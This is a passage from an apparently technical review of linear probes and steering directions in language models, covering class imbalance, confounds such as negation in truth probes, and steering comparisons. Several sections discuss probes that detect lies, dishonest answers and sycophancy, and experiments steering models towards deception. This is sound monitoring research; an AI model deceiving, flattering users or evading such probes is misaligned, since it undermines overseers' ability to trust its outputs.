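Class imbalance can make a probe much worse at detecting a less common kind of positive. Suppose the negatives scatter around the origin with variance 1 in every direction. Nine tenths of the positives sit in a tight cluster at (3, 0), which might be lies told in role-play, and the rest sit at (0, 3), which might be deliberate underperformance. The mean of the positives is (2.7, 0.3), so when positives are extremely rare, the logistic direction lies 6 degrees from the first axis. It separates the role-play lies from the negatives almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the underperformance is 0.63. When positives and negatives are equally common, the direction lies about 40 degrees from the first axis, and the AUROCs are about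 0.99 for the role-play lies and 0.97 for the underperformance.

Class balance changes the direction because it changes the probe's errors. If a probe trained on balanced classes misses the smaller cluster, it makes large errors there, and those errors pull the weights towards that cluster. When positives are extremely rare, the probe's error is close to 1 on every positive, so the hardest examples don't pull on the weights more than the others.

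Owen suggests fitting a separate logistic regression for each cluster and pooling the results. This gives several directions instead of one, which is fine for monitoring. It also raises the question of whether the label corresponds to a single feature of the model.

### A fixed penalty acts more strongly on a rare class

Class balance can change a penalised direction even if the logistic model is exactly right. As in the argument about erasing a concept, the gradient of the average loss at zero weights is $-\pi(1-\pi)$ times the mean difference $d$. The curvature of the loss there is $\pi(1-\pi)\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, with $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ again the covariance of all the data. Adding an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ and solving for the minimum gives, for small weights,

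$$\Big(\Sigma_{\text{tot}} + \frac{\lambda}{\pi(1-\pi)}\, I\Big)\, w \approx d$$

The effect of the penalty depends on its strength divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of positives. The divisor is 0.25 at 50% positives and 0.0099 at 1%, so the same penalty on the average loss acts about 25 times more strongly at 1%.

In the earlier worked example, a nuisance feature lies at 60 degrees to the concept, and both classes have the same covariance. Without a penalty, the logistic direction is 28 degrees from the concept whatever the share of positives. With a penalty of 0.1 on the average loss, the approximation gives an angle of about 25 degrees when 50% of examples are positive and 7 degrees when 1% are. The direction is closer to the mean difference when positives are rarer only because the penalty is effectively stronger.

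Li, Adams and Bellotti found in simulations that penalised weights shrink to zero as the majority class grows. The predicted probabilities then all approach the share of positives. Under an L2 penalty on the average loss, the direction of the shrinking weights approaches the difference between the class means, so a probe that ranks examples by score still uses the data, however small its weights are. The paper's conclusion that the data stop mattering to the fit therefore applies to the predicted probabilities but not to the ranking.

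Much depends on whether the software averages the loss or sums it. Under a summed loss, the penalty acts in proportion to

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

If the total stays at 1,000 examples, going from 50% positives to 1% again makes the penalty about 25 times stronger. But if the number of positives stays at ten and the number of negatives grows from ten, the expression falls from $0.2\lambda$ towards $0.1\lambda$, so the penalty weakens by at most a factor of two. With the same $\lambda$, adding the same negatives can therefore turn the probe one way if they replace positives and the opposite way if the number of positives stays fixed.

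### What weighting and resampling repair

The usual remedy for imbalance is to multiply the loss on each rare example by a weight. Copying the rare examples has the same effect. If each positive counts $k$ times, the fit behaves as if the share of positives were

$$\pi' = \frac{k\pi}{k\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

With unlimited data, weights that make the two classes count equally would turn the 14-degree direction in the table back to 45 degrees and restore the 40-degree direction in the example with two clusters. *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance* (Li, Bellotti and Adams, 2019) extends Owen's result to weighted and penalised fits, so weighting alone doesn't avoid it. A fixed weight of 10 only delays the limit, because the number of negatives keeps growing and the weight has to grow with it.

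Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities, which refer to an artificial population with equal classes. If the logistic model is right, adding $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to the balanced probe's scores corrects the probabilities. Otherwise, the researcher has to recalibrate on data with realistic class shares.

Neither weighting the positives nor copying them reduces the noise from having so few. Ten positives contain the same information whether each counts once or a hundred times. Class weights don't affect the mean difference, but discarding negatives until the classes are equal makes it noisier. In the example with ten positives, cutting the negatives from 990 to 10 raises the typical error from about 20 degrees to 27.

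Balancing the classes doesn't turn a readout direction into an encoding direction. In the table, the balanced logistic direction matches the mean difference only because the average of the two class covariances has the same variance on both axes. If both classes had covariance diag(1, 4), the logistic direction would lie at 14 degrees regardless of the class shares or weights.

Weights can also have no effect on the direction if the classes are separable and the penalty is close to zero. Only the positions of the examples nearest the boundary matter then, so counting an example a hundred times doesn't move the boundary. New negatives can still rotate it if some of them are closer to the positives than the old ones were.

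### Measurements on language-model probes

Most of the recent evidence concerns detection. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table gives the average change in AUROC from using the extra negatives, for the five best probes.

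| Test | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam text messages, with probes trained on emails | +0.012 | −0.011 |

Extra negatives clearly help when positives are very scarce, but the benefit mostly disappears by 50 positives. The benefit also transfers poorly, and on text messages extra negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points with few positives and by 6 points with more positives.

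We can't tell from these results how class share affects the direction, because the training sets differ in more than their balance. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight in their linear probes, so the effective share of positives was 50% in both training sets. They also used the same penalty for both, with a loss summed over examples. With ten positives, one training set has 20 examples and the other has 1,760, so the penalty is effectively 88 times weaker in the second. The gain in AUROC could come from a better estimate of how negatives vary, from the weaker penalty, or from both.

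Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because the synthetic emails were too alike. The classifier that compares each activation with the two class means got much worse. Mean-difference directions may have the same problem, since repetitive synthetic examples can move a class mean.

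Plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. *PRISM* (2026) reports a probe for violations by tool-using language models that was 93.8% accurate, while always predicting the majority class would have been 99.9% accurate. The probe's balanced accuracy was 96.9%, which means it caught essentially every violation and raised false alarms on about 6% of the other responses. The catch rate is uncertain, though, because it was measured on only a handful of violations. *PRISM* also used balanced accuracy to choose which layer's probe to keep, so those few examples influenced the choice of direction.

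*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 examples of each class, partly to keep class imbalance from affecting the direction. But the paper uses the mean difference as its direction, and imbalance makes that estimate noisier without biasing it. Balancing matters more for the Fisher direction, which the paper uses to measure accuracy.

The closest work on direction itself comes from image networks. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyses the logistic weight vectors used in TCAV, which tests whether a network's output depends on a concept. Researchers typically have about 50 images of a concept but can draw as many random images as they like, so the paper uses Owen's setting, with a fixed set of positives and a growing set of negatives. It examines how many random images are needed for a stable vector. A stable vector may still be tilted, because in Owen's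 limit the weights converge to a direction that depends on the covariance of the random images.

We still lack measurements of the angle between language-model probes trained on the same activations at different class shares. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the class shares but measured only detection, and Ying and colleagues used datasets that were all close to balanced. A fair test would hold the number of positives and the effective penalty fixed while changing the class share, then compare the resulting angles with those between probes trained on separate samples at the same share. The 62-degree turn shows the effect unequal covariances can have, but how far real probes turn is still unknown.

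## Features that vary with the concept in the training data

Classes of equal size can still differ in more than the concept. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about famous cities and the false ones mostly about obscure towns, fame is a confound. Unlike a nuisance feature, a confound has a different average in each class, which can make the mean difference a worse guide to the concept than a trained probe.

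### A direction 39 degrees from the concept

Suppose a concept and a confound each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and agree in 90% of examples. The concept moves activations by 1 along the first axis, and the confound by 1 along the second. The confound averages 0.9 when the concept is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, so the mean difference is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees from the concept's direction.

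The Fisher direction divides each component by the variance within a class. The concept is constant within a class, so only noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, contributes along the first axis. The confound still varies, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 along the second:

$$w \propto \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\; \frac{0.8}{0.09 + \sigma^2}\right)$$

With a noise variance of 0.01, this is (100, 8), which is 5 degrees from the concept. With a noise variance of 1, it is proportional to (1, 0.73), which is 36 degrees away. The table's last column is for new data in which the confound always has the opposite value to the concept.

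| Direction | Noise variance | Angle from the concept | AUROC, same distribution | AUROC, confound reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.01 | 39° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 5° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 39° | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Fisher | 1 | 36° | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Concept's own axis | 1 | 0° | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With little noise, the ranking from the nuisance-feature example reverses, and the trained probe is much closer to the concept. With a lot of noise, the confound is useful evidence about the label, so a good detector will use it. Using the confound raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81 on data like the training data, but lowers it to 0.56 when the confound's correlation with the label reverses.

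Ridge regression adds $\lambda$ to both variances, just as extra noise would, so a penalty of 1 turns the low-noise probe away from the concept, from 5 degrees to 36. This is also the reverse of the nuisance-feature example, where a stronger penalty brought the probe closer to the concept.

The probe does well here only because the concept is easy to read. If the noise variance were 1 on the concept's axis and 0.01 on the confound's, the Fisher direction would be (1, 8), 83 degrees from the concept. Haufe and colleagues' conversion wouldn't help, because multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance gives back the mean difference, which includes the confound. If the two features always agreed, the labelled data couldn't distinguish the concept from the confound.

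### Probes use features they don't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study a set-up that should favour the probe. In it, the concept has its own coordinates, separate from all other features, and those coordinates alone classify every example correctly. They prove that the widest-margin probe still gives weight to other features if those features also separate the labels among the examples nearest the boundary.

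To see why, start with a probe that uses only the concept, and suppose its nearest examples are at distance 1 from the boundary. In each of them the confound lies a distance $m$ on the side that matches the label. Tilting the weights towards the confound by a small angle $\varepsilon$ changes the distance to

$$\cos\varepsilon + m\sin\varepsilon \approx 1 + m\varepsilon$$

Tilting the direction toward the confound by a small angle $\varepsilon$ adds a gain proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the loss from the cosine is proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt widens the margin. Examples in which the confound has the wrong value can prevent this only if they are among the nearest to the boundary.

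The tilt does the most harm when someone uses the probe to remove a concept. In the 39-degree example, let $c$ be the concept and $z$ the confound, and suppose a later layer reads only $z$. Projecting out the 39-degree direction changes the value that layer reads from $z$ to $0.61z - 0.49c$, which makes its input depend directly on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained to ignore a concept, so removing the concept correctly should not change them. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and projected out its weights. Whenever the concept was correlated with the classifier's labels, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping when accuracy first dropped could also make a classifier depend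 on the concept. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the resulting classifier's predictions shifted by about 25 percentage points when the concept changed. Elazar and colleagues' test, which removes a probe's directions and checks for a drop in performance, would wrongly indicate that the original classifiers had been using the concept.

LEACE came a year later and doesn't need repeated projections, but it still alters the confound because it has to make the class means equal along every axis. In the low-noise example, it changes the reading of $z$ to $0.94z - 0.75c$. A method that removes all linear information about a label can't preserve another feature that predicts the label, so the confound has to be addressed in the data.

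### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known confound in truth probes appears when sentences are negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. After training on six other topics, the probes classified scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 37–41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These probes were small multilayer networks, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes.

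A probe that learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. A lower score suggests that the probe learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But the resulting probes mostly detected whether the sentence contained a negation, and were 50–57% accurate.

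Marks and Tegmark suggest that the confound may be how closely the words in a statement are associated. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". The correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated statements.

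Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed that two directions are involved. Let $g$ be a displacement that truth produces in every statement, and $h$ one that it produces in plain statements but with the opposite sign in negated ones. The mean differences are then $g + h$ for plain statements and $g - h$ for negated ones. If we score negated statements along the direction from plain ones, the gap between true and false is

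$$(g + h)\cdot(g - h) = \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2$$

So whatever the angle between $g$ and $h$, the direction transfers if $g$ is longer and gets the labels backwards if $h$ is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a truth probe generalises to negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the layer. Logistic probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had analysed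 layer 12, so their two directions may reflect one stage of the model's processing.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure to transfer to negated statements more to the language model than to the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, transferred on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and transferred on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. The Llama-3.1-8B probes also used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Probes from a deeper layer might therefore have transferred better.

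### How far truth directions transfer

If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, $h$ cancels and the mean difference is $g$, the average of $g + h$ and $g - h$.

Marks and Tegmark had already found that this kind of training helps. They trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. Adding negated statements to the city statements raised average accuracy, mostly by improving results on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements also helped, although most of the test sets weren't about numbers. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on these comparisons were over 95% accurate at judging translations of Spanish words, which shared topics or wording can't easily explain.

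They also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely last words in nonfactual text. These probes classified statements as true or false accurately where truth was strongly correlated with probability, as in the plain translation statements, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. The models therefore linearly represent some information about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

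Probes transfer less well across a wider range of tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets from trivia to mathematics. Probes for two of the trivia datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Most other pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on other tasks. Neither training a probe on six tasks nor taking the best linear combination of the six tasks' probe weights produced a good probe for the seventh.

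By contrast, Ying and colleagues found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a single probe trained on every domain worked in every domain. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Azizian and colleagues' probe trained on all seven tasks also performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. Azizian and colleagues got about the same performance by adding up the separate probes' weights. A joint probe can therefore succeed by combining separate directions, so its success isn't good evidence for a shared feature. Testing a probe on a domain left entirely out of its training data is a harder test.

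The label can also be ambiguous, because in most datasets a false statement is also one that the user wouldn't expect from an honest assistant. Ying and colleagues separated the two by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. We would expect this if the activations still mainly represented literal truth, since the labels in this dataset are reversed relative to literal truth.

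A probe may fail to transfer because it learned a confound or because the model doesn't represent the concept in the new texts. Training a new probe on those texts helps to distinguish the two. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the model represented some of the information for the longer lists, but the first probe had the wrong direction for it.

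Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the same logic throughout *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, then trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like the model's training data. A confound in the original dataset can't explain this, because the new probes were neither trained nor tested on that dataset. Some of the effect may occur because the model misreads the text, for example by not recognising a misspelt city name. Larger Llama models were no more robust and perhaps less so, although Bao and colleagues found that stronger models handled negation better.

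### What word statistics alone can predict

Word choice is a possible confound in almost any text dataset. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeats published probing studies with static word vectors to measure how much word choice could explain. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, and a text's vector is the average of its words' vectors, with no network processing the text.

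| Property | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude of places (R²) | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of a historical figure's death (R²) | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Sentences about pain versus controls (AUROC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |

The language models did better, but much of their advantage in locating places came from identifying the country. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything linearly predictable from a place's country, and the probe's R² for latitude and longitude fell to 0.01 or less. A "latitude direction" in this model may therefore be mostly a mixture of country directions.

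Banning the obvious words doesn't remove the confound, because a story about desperation can leave out "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a divorce. In stories written without naming the character's emotion, static vectors separated each of twelve emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84–0.88.

The pain study by Tagliabue and colleagues also shows how much the choice of negative examples matters. Their pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the fear direction when the negatives for pain included frightening sentences, because the mean difference then subtracts some of the fear. When they used neutral sentences as the negatives for both directions, the cosine was 0.58. Averaged word vectors showed the same pattern.

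The pain directions in all 25 language models also separated pain from intense positive experiences, while static vectors did so only weakly (AUROC 0.66–0.71), so the evidence doesn't prove that language models have only word associations.

### Remedies and their limits

A common remedy is to write examples in matched pairs that differ only in the concept. Subtracting within pairs cancels everything the two texts share, even in a small sample. In Ying and colleagues' dataset of sycophantic lies, both members of a pair have the same question and user biography, and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply. But subtraction can't cancel anything that changes with the concept. Replacing "France" with "Australia" makes "Paris is in France" false, but also makes the words in the sentence less closely associated. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairs that break such correlations,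 but warn that the pairs must be varied enough to cover every aspect of the confound.

A researcher who has identified a confound can balance the dataset so that the confound is equally common in both classes. In the 39-degree example, this means giving a weight of nine to each of the 10% of examples where the concept and the confound disagree. The mean difference then becomes (1, 0), whatever the noise, because the confound has become a nuisance feature. The weighting makes the estimate noisier, though, so 1,000 weighted examples give about the same precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

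Balancing requires examples that have the concept without the confound, or the reverse, and these are sometimes unavailable. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth they can settle. In such a dataset, "true" applies to nearly the same statements as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Splitting the mean difference into autoencoder latents may reveal a confound that nobody thought of, but the researcher still has to decide which latent represents truth.

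Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise its labels. The researcher trains the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word. Bao and colleagues used a related control, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on this copy, compared with 1.00 on the trained model, so the probes did not create the distinction themselves. A confounded probe would still pass both controls, because the trained model represents the confound. Static word vectors are a better control when the suspected confound is vocabulary.

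The most direct check is to test the probe where the confound should reverse. New topics aren't enough, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes handled new topics well and failed on negations. Kumar and colleagues propose a score for this:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe}}\,\right|$$

One test compares an ordinary probe with a clean probe trained on data where the confound never varies. It measures both probes' accuracy only on examples where the confound disagrees with the label. If the ordinary probe gets 60% of these examples right and the clean one 90%, the score is (90 − 60)/90, or 0.33. A score near 0 rules out only the tested confound, so the probe may still rely on others.

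For lies, even labelling new test data is difficult, because someone has to establish what the model believes. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. A language model that judged the same reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than the activation probes. Part of that lead comes from the verification, which favoured beliefs that show up in the written reasoning.

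## Which directions change what the model does

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs, or project it out, and measure the change in the output. Balancing a dataset can't show this, though it can stop a probe from learning a confound. In the first comparisons, the mean difference had much more effect than the logistic direction. Part of this gap may come from how far the experimenters moved the activations along each direction. Some mean differences that detect a concept well also push the output the wrong way.

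### Early comparisons on truthfulness

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of steering directions with Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making a language model more truthful. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the method trains a logistic probe on the output of each attention head and steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues tried steering those heads along the probe's weights, the mean difference, and a direction from contrast-consistent search. The mean difference worked clearly better than the other two, so the method uses probes only to choose which heads to steer.

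Marks and Tegmark measured the gap in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Their prompt gave two translations of Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They had already used activation patching to find which activations encoded whether a statement was true, mainly those at its last word and full stop. They took directions found without using any translations, and added each one to those activations to make a false statement seem true, or subtracted it to make a true one seem false.

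They scored each direction by its normalised indirect effect. Let $P$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

$$\frac{P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{false}}}{P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{false}}}$$

so 1 means that the model labels steered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is for making false statements seem true and the second for the reverse.

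| Training statements | 13B, logistic | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
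| Nonfactual text with likely or unlikely last words | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in all ten comparisons in the smaller model, often by a lot. In the larger model it did so in seven of ten, and most of the gaps were small. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the translations, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in effect.

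The directions in the last row come from text that is neither true nor false, yet the mean difference changed the smaller model's answers almost as much as the one from city statements did. A large effect therefore may not mean that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect arises because truth and probability are highly correlated in the translations (0.95). Even within a single method, higher accuracy can accompany a smaller effect. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations, but cut the mean difference's effect on false statements in the smaller model from 0.71 to 0.26.

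### The logistic step is shorter

Marks and Tegmark chose the length of each step so that, by the probe's own scoring, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. Let $u$ be the probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the length of the step. The rule requires

$$u \cdot (\mu^- + c\,u) = u \cdot \mu^+$$

and therefore

$$c = u \cdot d = \lVert d \rVert \cos\varphi$$

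where $d$ is the mean difference and $\varphi$ is the angle between it and the probe's direction. The mean-difference step is $d$ itself. The logistic step is shorter by a factor equal to the cosine between the two directions. At 28 degrees, the angle in the earlier worked example, it is 12% shorter. With a cosine of 0.069, the average in Llama-3.1-8B, it would be only 7% as long.

This could account for much of the gap. If the two directions were equally effective per unit of length and the effect grew in proportion to length, a cosine of 0.17 would produce the gap between 0.13 and 0.77, and a cosine of 0.21 would produce the gap between 0.19 and 0.90.

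There is still a good argument for the rule. If a later layer reads truth with weights $\beta$, a step $s$ changes the reading by $\beta \cdot s$. If those weights are proportional to the probe's, so that $\beta = k\,u$ for some number $k$, the mean-difference step and the shorter logistic step both change the reading by $k\,(u \cdot d)$. The logistic direction's weak effect is therefore evidence that the model doesn't read truth with the probe's weights, at least if its reading is linear, but it isn't evidence that a longer step in the same direction would fail.

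AxBench avoided the problem by trying many strengths for each direction, and the mean difference still steered more than twice as well as probe weights.

### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio used Marks and Tegmark's rule for step length, but tried multiples of that step from −2 to 2. A doubled logistic step is still shorter than a single mean-difference step if the cosine between the two directions is below 0.5.

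They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards deception, sycophancy, and treating a situation as high-stakes. They compared the mean-difference direction with two directions from logistic-regression probes. One probe used activations averaged over tokens, as the mean difference did, and the other learned how much weight to give each token. They steered five neighbouring layers at once, with a separate direction for each.

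They measured the effect in two ways. In the first, they steered only the tokens of a transcript without the behaviour, and the model answered yes or no to whether the behaviour was present. In the second, they steered the model as it wrote its own replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 of them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. The table gives the normalised indirect effect on the yes-or-no answers at a multiple of 1.

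| Transcripts | Mean difference | Logistic | Logistic, learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, like the training data | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Deception, same reply in honest and deceptive contexts | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| High stakes, like the training data | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
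| Sycophancy, like the training data | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For deception and high stakes, the mean difference had the largest effect wherever steering had much effect. Its lead grew at a multiple of 2, where its effect was 1.53 on the first kind of deception, compared with 0.13 for the plain logistic direction, and 1.34 on real conversations, compared with 0.32.

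The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where only logistic regression with learned token weights steered well. The mean difference behaved erratically. On arithmetic, its effect was 0.22 at half strength, −0.92 at full strength and 0.40 at double strength.

Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to their data. The sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ only near the end, usually in the final word. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference, while learned weights can concentrate on the words that differ. A mean difference taken from the last token alone was the best detector of sycophancy, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with it. So the reversal may depend more on the choice of tokens than on the choice between logistic regression and mean differences.

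The model's own replies often changed much less than its yes-or-no answers. In role-play, deception ratings stayed within 1.3 points of their unsteered value of 6.7. On real conversations, adding twice the mean difference moved the yes-or-no answers by more than the full gap between the classes, but raised the high-stakes rating of the replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts like the training data, however, the same vector raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54.

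For sycophancy, the two measures disagreed. Steering with the mean difference at full strength raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to more than 9, but the yes-or-no answers moved in the opposite direction. Coherence also fell from 8.58 to 2.88 on prompts like the training data, and sycophancy ratings of such garbled text are hard to interpret. Nobody has checked this judge's ratings against human ratings.

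The choice of layers also favoured the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio steered in the layers where the mean difference had the most effect on training examples, and they acknowledge that this is a mild bias. Logistic directions might have steered better in other layers.

### Where logistic directions do as well

A much larger comparison found that neither the mean difference nor the probe was consistently better. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 50 prompts and 150 concepts that ranged from using emojis to answering as a caring peer. For each concept, they computed a mean difference and trained a linear probe on 50 positive and 50 negative texts. They tried 45 steering strengths for the mean difference and 18 for the probe. A language model counted an answer as a success if it showed the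 concept and still addressed the prompt coherently.

| Model | Mean difference | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The rates are low partly because they include strengths that were too weak or too strong. They also depend on which strengths Fan and colleagues tried for each method, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the probe's weights needed multiples about 20 times larger than the mean difference did to have a comparable effect. If both had been tested at the same multiple, the probe's direction would have seemed to do almost nothing.

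Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) come close to that conclusion in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered answers to questions about climate towards one of four values, such as social justice. Their logistic probes detected whether a question involved a value, while their mean differences compared activations under a neutral prompt with those under a prompt to adopt a persona that stresses the value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was only 0.01 to 0.09, and they call the probe directions "causally inert".

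The paper's steering results don't support that description. A language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the answer that put more emphasis on a given value. The net effect is how often it chose the steered answer when judging the intended value, minus the average for the other three values. In Llama-3.2-3B, with every vector rescaled to the same length, the net effect was 5.8 percentage points for the logistic directions and 5.9 for the mean differences. The low cosines can't be attributed to the method alone either, because the directions also come from different contrasts, one based on whether a question involves a value and the other on whether a prompt asks for emphasis on it.

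The four mean-difference vectors overlapped heavily, so steering towards one value also raised the others. Pan and colleagues removed this overlap by replacing each vector with a combination of the four that is perpendicular to the other three values' vectors. The mean differences then did much better, with a net effect of 14.0 points.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* shows that logistic directions can also steer well after averaging. It studies prompts in which the developer's instruction conflicts with the user's, for example when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user's instruction. The Fisher direction predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the mean difference, each in its best layer. Predicting from only which instructions conflicted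 and how the prompt worded them gave 0.80.

In the steering test, the unsteered model obeyed the developer in 13% of its usable answers. Steering with the average of four logistic directions, one for each kind of conflict tested, raised this to 53%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 40%, while each direction alone reached 11–26%. Averaging may help because each direction has parts that cancel nuisance features specific to its own kind of conflict, and averaging shrinks those parts while preserving what the directions share.

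The Fisher direction separated the classes best at the layer where the averaged direction worked, but it raised compliance only to 16% and caused refusals and repetition. The experiment didn't include the plain mean difference, so it can't show whether the averaged logistic direction was better than that. It does show that the quality of steered text needs checking, because one setting appeared to double compliance to 28%, but 98% of its answers were repetition loops.

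### Mean differences that push the wrong way

All these tests rely on the assumption that adding a mean difference either makes the concept more prominent or has no effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found mean differences that reliably make the concept less prominent. They studied individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, and willingness to accept correction.

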